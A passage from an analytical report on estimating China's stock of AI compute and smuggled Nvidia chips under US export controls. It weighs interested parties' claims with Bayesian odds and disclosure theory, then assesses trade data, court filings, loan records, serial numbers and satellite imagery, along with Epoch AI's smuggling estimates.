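RAND's commentary on the other side includes its authors' biographies but names no donors. Discounting Brookings because of its funders while trusting RAND because it lists none would penalise Brookings for its openness. An institution's general donors are also weak evidence about a particular estimate. It is more useful to check whether the authors show how they reached a number, but neither commentary gives a total for Chinese compute.

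### Serious smuggling and working controls

Some experts accept points that help the other side. The researcher Erich Grunewald, who has criticised Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed, considers smuggling a serious problem but doesn't think it makes the controls ineffective. McGuire supports tighter controls and would gain from a frightening figure, yet after Huang's Senate testimony he wrote that the number of diverted chips was still unknown and asked investigators to find it.

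Estimates of the world's stock of chips support Grunewald's position. ChinaTalk's estimates imply a world total of about 20 million H100e, so Epoch AI's interval for compute smuggled through 2025 is roughly 1.5% to 8% of that total. Smuggled chips could make up a large part of Chinese companies' compute and still leave them far behind the United States.

The controls may not be the cause of a small Chinese share, because China might have bought fewer chips than the US anyway. Sales from before the restrictions give a rough comparison. Wells Fargo, in a note that Culper quotes, wrote that China had once accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Culper is right that China still drove over 20% in fiscal 2026, Chinese demand hardly shrank as a share of Nvidia's sales, and much of it moved to other countries.

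Opponents could call that a failure. Supporters could reply that Washington can cut off access to chips rented in Malaysia more easily than to chips already in Shanghai, and that Moonshot's cancelled Indonesian deal shows that the November rule is starting to cut off such access.

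## When should an interested party's statement change an estimate?

Almost everyone who publishes a figure for Chinese compute gains from being believed, so an analyst who ignored interested parties would have few sources left. An interested party's statement is useful if the party would be more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, uses the ratio of those two likelihoods to calculate how much the statement should change an estimate.

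### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less so. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Its ratio is exactly 1, so it should not change the estimate.

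Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain lab holds restricted chips. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The lab then denies having any. If labs with restricted chips would deny it 95% of the time, and labs without them practically always would (all these percentages are invented), the calculation is:

1.5 × (0.95 ÷ 1) = 1.425

Odds of 1.425 correspond to a probability of 1.425 ÷ 2.425, or about 59%. The denial may be true, but it barely helps the analyst, because the lab would almost certainly have issued it either way.

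Now suppose that the lab admits to having restricted chips. If 5% of labs that have them would admit it, and 0.1% of labs that don't would say so by mistake, the result is very different:

1.5 × (0.05 ÷ 0.001) = 75

That is a probability of about 99%. But on these numbers, the analyst should expect such an admission only about 3% of the time, and a nearly useless denial otherwise.

The 99% probability depends heavily on how rare false admissions are. If 1% of labs without restricted chips would claim to have them, perhaps to impress investors, the ratio drops from 50 to 5 and the probability to 88%. A leaked admission is weaker evidence still, because someone may have forged it. If there is an extra 2% chance of a forgery, whether or not the lab has the chips, the ratio is 7% ÷ 2.1%, or about 3.3, and the probability is 83%. An analyst should allow for forgery when using DeepSeek's leaked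 investor meeting.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A company's denial to a reporter is close to this. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that wants to put able workers in a demanding job and less able ones in an easier job. The firm can believe what a worker says about her ability if she would be miserable in the wrong job. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays more, she will claim to be able either way, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

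A lab wants officials in Washington to believe it has no restricted chips, whether or not it does, so in talking to them it is like the worker who always wants the better-paid job. When it tells users what hardware they need to run its model, it is more like the worker who wants the right job, because a wrong answer would annoy users and make the model look bad.

Most cases fall between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and whose interests partly match the listener's. They found that the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. In general, the more similar their interests are, the more the listener can learn.

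Suppose a lab has between 0 and 100,000 H100e, and listeners consider every figure in that range equally likely. The lab wants them to believe it has 10,000 fewer than it does. If it gives an exact figure, listeners might add 10,000 to correct for the bias. But as Farrell and Rabin point out, a speaker who expects a correction can exaggerate more. The lab would understate by 20,000, and the correction would fail.

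Listeners can still believe the lab if it only ever says "under 70,000" or "over 70,000". They take the first to mean 35,000 on average and the second to mean 85,000. A lab with exactly 70,000 would like them to believe 60,000, which is 25,000 from either estimate, so it doesn't mind which it says. A lab with less than 70,000 does better by saying "under", and one with more does better by saying "over", so both tell the truth even though both would like to understate.

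If the lab wanted to understate by only 1,000, it could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, but if it wanted to understate by 25,000 or more, nothing it said would be credible. An analyst should therefore read an interested party's exact figure as a rough range, and widen the range when the party has more to gain. Adjusting the figure by a fixed percentage for bias works only if the party doesn't expect the adjustment.

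### Why silence should reveal bad news

The result is very different when listeners can check what a speaker says. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller does best by stating the exact number.

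Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

Almost no lab publishes a full inventory of its chips, and a lab's silence is only weak evidence of smuggling. Under the theory of voluntary disclosure, every lab without restricted chips would publish an inventory to prove it, and the labs that stayed silent would look guilty. But the theory rests on three conditions that the chip market doesn't meet.

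One condition is that buyers can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom notes that this means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A lab could prove that it has 2,048 H800s by letting someone count them, but it would be much harder to prove that it has no more chips in another building or in another company's name. An innocent lab therefore gains little from publishing a list, because sceptics can always say that the list is incomplete.

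The theory also requires disclosure to cost the company nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, calls information "proprietary" if releasing it could change a company's future earnings. A list of restricted chips fits that definition, because a lab that published one could lose its supplier. Zhu explains in slides on Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model that when disclosure is costly, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or has good news that isn't worth the cost of disclosing.

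Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and labelling it costs the seller as much as 20 apples are worth. A seller with 40 apples gains nothing from a label. After paying for it, he would be left with the value of 20 apples, and if he stays silent, buyers will assume he has between 0 and 40, or 20 on average. Sellers with fewer than 40 therefore stay silent, and buyers value an unlabelled box at 20 apples, instead of at nothing as they would if labelling were free.

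A lab with many restricted chips probably has more to lose by disclosing its compute than a lab with few, so silence is somewhat more incriminating than in the apple example. But labs with legal chips also have something to lose, as Tencent's experience with its H20s shows.

Finally, buyers have to know that the seller knows what is in the box. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, build on Dye's work to study what happens when buyers are unsure. If half of the sellers have never counted their apples, a silent seller may not know the number. Buyers would then value an unlabelled box at about 41 apples, even if labels were free, and informed sellers with fewer than 41 could stay silent and pass as ignorant.

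Nvidia may not know where a customer's customer sent a server, whereas a lab presumably knows what is in its own data centres. Nvidia's failure to report a diversion is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than a lab's failure to mention its own machines.

In the model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), when full disclosure breaks down, a manager discloses only news that is favourable enough. An analyst who averaged the chip counts that labs chose to publish, and assumed that labs that published nothing were similar, would reproduce this bias towards favourable news.

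### When states hide their strength and when they show it

Governments face a similar problem when they try to tell rivals how strong they are. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that states may exaggerate their strength to win concessions, or hide it so that a rival can't prepare. In his model, an announcement that a state can make without sacrifice or risk has no effect on the rival. Weak and strong states alike would make whichever announcement brought the smallest demands, so the rival learns nothing from it.

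A state may be unable to reveal its strength even when it wants to. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew much more about their own reformed army and had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and Japan would have made winning less likely by explaining how it planned to win.

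China has the same difficulty if it wants to persuade Washington that export controls have failed. The most convincing proof would be to show officials the restricted chips and explain how they arrived, but that would also tell them which routes to close.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability if they could replace it and if the rival would struggle to respond. Green and Long's earlier *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) gives examples. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret because the Soviets could make their submarines quieter. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans took years to regain some of the ability. By contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet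 air-defence communications. Green and Long suggest that this carried little risk because the ability was hardly unique and the Soviet air-defence forces were slow to change.

By this reasoning, we would expect Chinese labs and officials to hide their access to restricted chips, because a good smuggling route is hard to replace and Washington can close one quickly once it knows the supplier. We would expect them to be more willing to talk about domestic chips, because American officials can't cut off the supply. That is roughly what they do, although a ministry, a city government and a private lab don't act as one. We would expect them to be less open about the foreign memory inside domestic chips, because Washington can still act against its suppliers.

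A party can also reveal some facts while concealing others. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of China's guided-missile destroyers. Outsiders can see that the ships look like American ones but can't easily judge how well they would fight. Similarly, Meituan's announcement about LongCat-2.0 gave the number of chips but not their name or speed.

A state may reveal a capability to make its rivals overreact. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures meant to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. An alarming Chinese figure may therefore be deliberate, and an analyst should ask what its publisher might want Americans to do about it.

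### Weighing a particular statement

A statement against interest deserves extra weight because few people would make it if it were false, which makes the denominator in the odds formula small. The analyst first has to identify the speaker's interest, which can be difficult. A lab that says it is short of chips may lose customers but may also win subsidies, so the statement is against interest only if the lab expects to lose more than it gains.

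The penalty for lying also matters. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier models into those where speakers can't lie and those where lying carries no penalty. Testimony and share prospectuses fall in between, since a false statement is possible but risky. Suppose only half of the labs with restricted chips would deny having them in a prospectus, and the rest would leave the subject out. The denial has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers the analyst's estimate from 60% to 43%. The same words in a press interview lowered it only to 59%.

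A lab may want investors to think it has plenty of chips and Washington to think it has few. It can give each a convenient figure in private, but a public figure reaches both, so the two incentives to misstate partly cancel out. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) shows that a speaker can sometimes be informative in public even when neither audience could have learned anything from a private message. An analyst should therefore find out who was meant to hear a statement, as well as who eventually did. A leaked investor presentation, for example, still has the bias of a statement meant for investors.

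Repetition is the easiest thing to get wrong. Suppose that three news stories say that a lab has restricted chips, and that each would be three times as likely to appear if the claim were true. If the stories are independent, the ratios multiply:

1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 40.5, or about 98%

If all three rely on one official, there is really only one piece of evidence:

1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or about 82%

The chance that the claim is false is about 2% in the first case and 18% in the second. Journalists often can't name their sources, so an analyst may not know which case applies. The safer approach is to start from an 82% chance that the claim is true and go higher only if the stories contain details that the reporters couldn't have taken from each other, such as different documents or places.

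A change of position can reveal more than the position itself. If a company has issued the same denial for two years, repeating it adds almost nothing, but if the company stops, something has probably changed. Jung and Kwon describe a case in which outsiders discover bad news and managers then publish information showing that things are less bad than people feared. The information may be accurate, but its timing suggests that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, if Alibaba responded to another news story by finally naming the chips it rented to Moonshot, analysts should be more confident that the name was correct than that Alibaba had only just learned it.

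A speaker may change position for a mundane reason, or in response to evidence that the analyst has already counted, as with Jensen Huang's admission that smuggling occurs. The right ratio compares how likely the speaker was to change position if the claim was true with how likely the change was if the claim was false, given everything that was public at the time.

### When a suspect statement is true

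The main objection to this approach is that analysts can misjudge motives and dismiss true statements. This happened before the First World War. On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Such warnings were true, but Fearon writes that they had little effect on German leaders because those leaders knew Russia had a reason to bluff.

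The German reasoning was partly sound. Russia might well have issued the same warning if it had been bluffing, so the words alone were weak evidence that it would fight, but they were no evidence that it would back down. If German leaders had been unsure before the warning, they should have been just as unsure afterwards.

A lab that has restricted chips and a strong motive to lie will nearly always deny having them. An innocent lab will deny it at least as often, so the ratio of the first probability to the second can rise to 1 but normally can't exceed it. A denial from a Chinese company or Nvidia can therefore be worthless as evidence, but it normally shouldn't make an analyst more suspicious.

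The best safeguard is to write down, before using a statement, how often this speaker would make it if it were true and how often if it were false. People who suspect a speaker tend to think only about the second. An analyst who is unsure how readily a guilty lab would lie should do the calculation for both a high and a low rate of lying. With the numbers above, a denial leaves the probability at 59% if 95% of guilty labs would lie and at 43% if only half would, so the analyst should report that range.

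Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, which is some reason not to assume that an interested party lies whenever lying would help it. In one experiment they cite, people who could talk while bargaining reached better deals than should have been possible if everyone lied whenever it helped them. The experiment involved individuals, and a company with lawyers and a press office may behave differently.

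A source's record is a better guide than a general view of human honesty. Nvidia's records later supported DeepSeek's claim to have used H800s, and China's official compute total for March 2026 came close to an outside estimate. Each is a reason to take the same source's next figure more seriously, if it is the same kind of figure. A ministry that counts data centres accurately could still be wrong about the growth rate, and a lab that was open about legal chips has not shown that it would be open about smuggled ones.

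## Which evidence does not rest on the parties' word?

Customs offices, lenders and satellites also produce evidence about Chinese compute, mostly for reasons unrelated to export controls. Little of it is completely independent of the parties, since a shipper fills in the customs form and a borrower describes the servers it is pledging. Each kind of record also misses a different part of the compute stock.

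### Mirror trade statistics

A server sold from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's statistics and as an import in China's. Economists compare these "mirror" statistics to find goods that one side didn't record. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, makes this comparison for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap of $3.2 billion.

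Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Smugglers need to deceive Malaysian officials but have less reason to deceive Chinese ones, since selling export-controlled chips is legal in China. In one case, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), customs officers inspecting the country's main airport in October 2026 found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country. A server exported under that description won't appear in Malaysia's figure for server exports.

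But mirror statistics rarely match even when nobody is smuggling. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries leave them out. If those costs added 10%, they would explain about $350 million of the gap. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, though this matters little over two years. One country may also classify a machine as a server and the other classify the same machine as computer parts.

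Routing could explain much more. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia correctly records an export to Singapore and China correctly records an import from Malaysia. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not count as Malaysian exports.

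The servers in the gap may also have been legal. Some may have had no AI chips, and others may have contained H20s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until April 2025. Malaysia did not require permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips until 2025, so for part of the period shippers had less reason to mislead Malaysian officials. Epoch AI rightly calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, but the pattern does not prove that $3 billion of servers were smuggled.

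If the whole gap consisted of restricted chips, it would be roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, or 7% to 10% of the compute ChinaTalk counts inside China. An analyst couldn't add this to the total from indictments, because some servers may be in both figures.

Mirror statistics also miss servers that smugglers misdescribe at both ends or send through other countries. Some chips leave China again. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of these companies says it got the chips from Malaysia.

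False declarations would also affect wider estimates based on customs records, such as the 10% Chinese share of AI compute in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Without a correction, a server smuggled out of Malaysia still counts as Malaysian.

Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. It also found purchases of at least 56 restricted chips by universities and research institutes in six months of Chinese government records. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

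### Court records

A guilty plea is among the best evidence that particular chips reached China, though a defendant may plead guilty to get a shorter sentence. Guilty pleas cover very little of the known smuggling. Epoch AI lists alleged diversion cases totaling about 282,000 H100e, and the plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 of them, or 0.6%. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of the total, and the allegations in both remain unproven.

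The Supermicro indictment covers $2.5 billion worth of servers. The only dollar amount prosecutors explicitly say reached China is $510 million, in April and May 2025, but they also wrote that "most of the servers" the front company ordered went there. An analyst could cite the indictment for $510 million, for more than $1.25 billion, or, carelessly, for the full $2.5 billion.

Court records also come out late. The indictment came in March 2026, ten months after the shipments it describes most precisely. Officials had put a hold on Supermicro's sales to the front company long before the case became public.

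### Loan and lease documents

Companies that borrow against servers have to describe them to the lender. Reuters searched a Chinese central-bank registry of such equipment for firms linked to Alice Huang, who used to control Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports that the search found up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, many of them at one Shanghai data centre. The records don't establish that the chips were banned, or when they entered China.

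One entry contains enough detail to narrow down the chip. It lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips, and gives their computing power as 989 petaflops:

989 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.97 petaflops per chip

An H100 performs 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits, so the figure fits if somebody multiplied that speed by 1,000 chips. H20s and A100s are far too slow to fit, but H800s, which were legal until November 2023, are as fast as H100s. The entry therefore suggests Hopper chips but doesn't show that anyone broke the law.

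The valuations are less reliable than the descriptions, because a borrower gains when the lender values its equipment more highly. Those 128 servers were valued at up to $450,000 each, while eight H100s cost about $272,000 at release. The difference might reflect the cost of the rest of the server, a black-market premium or a generous valuation. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026) adds that the values don't necessarily represent separate purchases, so a refinanced server could appear twice.

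An inventory at the same site lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 cards, which link servers together. Nvidia's own H100 servers use roughly one per GPU, so the cards could serve about 10,000 GPUs. The 764 items the companies borrowed against would hold only about 6,100 GPUs, even if all of them were eight-GPU servers. The site may have had other servers too, but the extra cards could also be spares or belong to other kinds of machine.

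Like Moonshot's disputed rental contract in Qingyang, such documents are better evidence that the hardware exists than of who uses it. They also leave out every company that paid cash.

### Physical inspection

An inspector can establish what is in a room on a given day without relying on the parties' word. In the Malaysian case, officers found servers where the paperwork listed components. But the inspected party may control which rooms the inspector sees, as Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed showed, and the owner can move the servers afterwards.

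Malaysian customs linked the 30 servers to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which officers seized 72 servers. These 102 servers are evidence of smuggling, but they don't belong in a count of China's stock because officers stopped them. Officials also would not name the final destination.

### Serial numbers, from tanks to server racks

A serial number can connect a machine in one country to a sale in another. In November 2026 Bloomberg's reporters found in Chinese loan documents the serial number of a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked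 site*). Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it.

Reports differ on what Gigabyte said three days later. TechSpot reports that the company had matched the number to a server it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that Gigabyte was still investigating whether it was the same rack. If the match is right, it is strong evidence that the server was diverted through Malaysia. Shuoyao could have copied the number from a rack elsewhere, but that would have been risky because lenders sometimes check their collateral.

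This method covers very little compute. The rack provides about 180 H100e, or 0.01% of the compute that ChinaTalk counts inside China. Completing the trail also requires the manufacturer to open its sales records.

During the Second World War, Allied economists used serial numbers to estimate a national total. They worked in the Economic Warfare Division of the US embassy in London and studied markings on captured German equipment, including tank gearboxes. If a factory numbers its parts from 1 upwards and the captured parts are a random sample, the total is roughly:

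total ≈ highest number seen + (highest number seen ÷ how many parts were seen) − 1

Suppose the Allies capture five gearboxes, and the highest serial number is 120. The estimated total is 120 + 120/5 − 1 = 143. The method assumes that the gap between the highest number seen and the true total is about as large as the average gap between the numbers seen.

Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie, who worked on the project, published the results in 1947 in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*. They compared monthly estimates of German tank production with German records that became available after the war.

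| Month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The conventional estimates, from sources such as agents and prisoners, were 4.5 to 8 times the actual figures. The serial-number estimates were 39% too high in the first month but within 10% in the other two. German factories had numbered the parts for their own purposes, so the numbers weren't distorted by anyone's wish to look strong or weak.

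The same formula wouldn't reveal how many Nvidia chips are in China. The tanks were all German, whereas the rack in Shanghai comes from a series that Gigabyte sells around the world. A sample of serial numbers would help estimate Gigabyte's total output, but not the share that reached China.

Estimating output from serial numbers could work much better for Huawei's Ascends. If Huawei numbered its chips in sequence, analysts could typically estimate the total to within about 10% from ten randomly chosen serial numbers. That would be accurate enough to settle the fourfold disagreement between the Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis over the 2025 total. Huawei could prevent this by scrambling the numbers or leaving gaps. A sample from a single data centre could also mislead, because its chips might all come from one batch.

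### Electricity

Chips need power and cooling, so an analyst can compare a company's purchases with the capacity of its buildings. If that capacity is too small, the chips are probably somewhere else. Grunewald raised this kind of objection to the Bangkok firm's Supermicro orders.

It is hard to tell from a finished model what hardware it was trained on. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (University of Virginia, 2025) calculated that 2,048 H800s could have achieved the efficiency DeepSeek reported, but could not confirm that the company had used them. It suggested looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

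Satellite images provide a rough check on the power of large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, using signs of activity such as moving fans on the cooling towers, water vapour and parked cars. In March 2026 the analysts saw a crane over one building and no vapour, so they didn't count it. By May its fans were turning, so they counted it. In August they estimated the site's power at 170 megawatts, excluding cooling and other overheads, and its compute at 81,000 H100 equivalents.

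Converting megawatts to chips requires more assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that the site uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. For a building due in 2028, with newer Ascends, its projection implies about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. Using the wrong ratio could therefore change an estimate by 70%, even if the power figure were correct.

Epoch AI also relies on a report that about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. If all the racks were full, the site would hold about 107,000 H100e. Satellite images show the cooling towers, but the occupancy rate came from someone on the ground, who may have had a reason to make the area look busy.

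This method works best for big, dedicated sites. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s and the rest of their servers would need less than 3 megawatts, about a sixtieth of Horinger's power, so they could go unnoticed in a shared building. Plans are even harder to check. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

### Why two estimates of 2.8 million are not strong confirmation

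ChinaTalk has estimated China's total stock of AI compute in two ways. Aqib Zakaria counted supply and got about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk breaks this down into about 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from domestic production and 1,026,000 from remote access. Nick Corvino estimated the compute needed to run China's AI workloads and also got about 2.8 million, though he rounds Zakaria's total to 2.7 million.

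Both writers report that they compared numbers only after finishing. There is no evidence that Corvino adjusted his answer to match, but with his method the two numbers could easily have matched by coincidence. He calls it less precise than counting supply, and acknowledges that both of them could be wrong "in ways that happen to equalize".

According to ChinaTalk, he started with chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses of finished models. He estimated that they would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumed that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, then added a pool of chips for training:

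237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 559,000

China must own many more chips than this, because some are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Corvino assumed that only 20% of the fleet is operating at any moment, so he divided his rounded total of 558,000 by 0.20 to get 2.8 million chips.

The 20% comes from conversations and what he calls the common range of estimates. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. If the people he consulted had worked out their percentages from a guess at China's total stock, the argument would also be circular.

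He may have allowed for idle chips twice. He defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips "doing anything at a given moment", but the 558,000 already includes idle ones. Spread over a year, his training budget of 298 million H100e-hours would keep about 34,000 H100e busy. Dividing only the busy chips by 20% gives half his total:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million

If the 20% instead means the share of chips that operators have put into service, his original calculation is right.

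The two totals may also cover different chips. Zakaria's includes more than a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Corvino's final step describes chips that China has bought. Corvino's total may be more comparable to the 1.8 million H100e inside China. Matching that figure would require a utilisation rate of 31%, just outside Corvino's range.

The workload estimate also relies partly on parties with a stake in the numbers. Corvino based his training figure on the GPU-hours that DeepSeek published for V3, then raised it by half because he thinks Chinese labs have strong incentives to understate their compute. For business use, he relied heavily on figures published by OpenAI. The correction to DeepSeek's number adds at most about 200,000 H100e to the total, much less than the uncertainty about utilisation.

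Together, the two estimates make a total far below 1 million or far above 6 million less likely, but they are weak evidence for 2.8 million in particular.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of record by how hard they are for an interested party to distort, starting with the hardest. The order is a judgement. The delays come from the cases above and may differ in other cases.

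| Evidence | Who could distort it | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number matched to a sale | A borrower who copies a number, or a manufacturer that withholds records | Individual machines | About a year after the sale |
| Customs inspection | A shipper who avoids the inspected route | Goods officers open, many of which never arrive | Days or weeks |
| Satellite images and power | An operator who hides chips in shared buildings or misreports occupancy | Large, dedicated sites | Two to three months |
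| Court records | Prosecutors who choose cases and describe their scale | Schemes that investigators detect | Ten months or more |
| Mirror trade statistics | Shippers and importers who misdescribe goods | Most recorded trade between two countries | About nine months after the period ends |
| Loan and lease documents | Borrowers who overvalue equipment or invent tenants | Equipment that secures financing | Weeks to two years |

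Mirror statistics have the broadest coverage of these sources, and serial numbers the narrowest. An analyst can use mirror statistics to find a suspicious route, then use serial numbers to check whether restricted chips travelled along it. Both kinds of evidence now exist for Malaysia, but evidence from one rack can't show how much of the $3.2 billion gap is smuggling.

None of these records measures remote access well, although it is the largest channel in ChinaTalk's supply count. A satellite image can show a data centre in Malaysia but not who rents its chips. The best records are the data centres' own customer lists, so estimates of remote access still depend heavily on companies that have a reason to keep their customers secret.

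## How can an estimate be corrected in numbers?

An indictment or a loan document shows only part of what smugglers moved, so an analyst has to estimate the rest. Epoch AI's April 2026 median estimate for smuggled chips physically taken into China through the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100e. Epoch published most of its inputs, so others can redo much of the calculation with different values.

### From allegations to a total

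Every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and ends up with someone in China, so Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling twice, once from evidence of diversion outside China and once from evidence of resale inside it. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range.

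The diversion half starts with 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Some of these allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI multiplies this total by an accuracy rate with a median of 80% and a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. It also assumes most smuggling stays hidden, so it divides the result by a detection rate with a median of about 25%. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

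A much simpler version of the model uses only the middle values:

alleged H100e × accuracy ÷ detection rate

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

Of the 282,000, about 111,000 is Epoch AI's conversion of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia's audit did not locate. Nvidia now says it has counted them all. An analyst who believes Nvidia would leave them out:

171,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 550,000

The table repeats both calculations for other detection rates.

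| Detection rate | With Megaspeed | Without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,368,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 547,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 228,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 171,000 |

At 80% the two corrections cancel out, and the total equals the sum of the allegations. The choice between Epoch AI's two ranges for the detection rate therefore matters mostly at the low end, where it changes the total by about a third.

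At a 25% detection rate, accepting the Megaspeed allegation adds 355,000 H100e to the estimate, more than three times the size of the allegation. Only 89,000 of that is for Megaspeed itself, and the other 266,000 is for undetected schemes, because dividing by 25% means assuming that three H100e went undetected for each one detected.

That assumption is hard to defend for the largest schemes. A company that imports 136,000 chips leaves customs records and attracts reporters, while a trader with a few dozen may never attract attention. Suppose, with invented rates, that half of the compute in large schemes comes to light but only a tenth of the compute in small ones. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 252,000 of the alleged H100e and the other ten cases about 30,000, so the total would be:

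(252,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.50) + (30,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 643,000

This is 29% below the first answer, although the allegations are the same.

A new allegation should also change the detection rate. In November 2026 Grunewald passed on a report that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. It is unclear how many were Megaspeed's. If none were, and all of them were Hoppers that arrived before 2026, leaving the detection rate at 25% would raise the simplified total to 1.67 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's interval. But such a large discovery would suggest that less remains hidden. If the true total were still 660,000, the accurate allegations would now cover 63% of it. An analyst therefore has to decide how much the report should raise the total and how much it should raise the detection rate.

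### Why the full model gives 530,000

Epoch AI's diversion half has a median of about 530,000 H100e, well below the simplified 900,000. The main reason is that it discounts individual cases before applying the general 80%. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. With the midpoint of each range, the calculation becomes:

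(141,000 × 0.75) + (111,000 × 0.50) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

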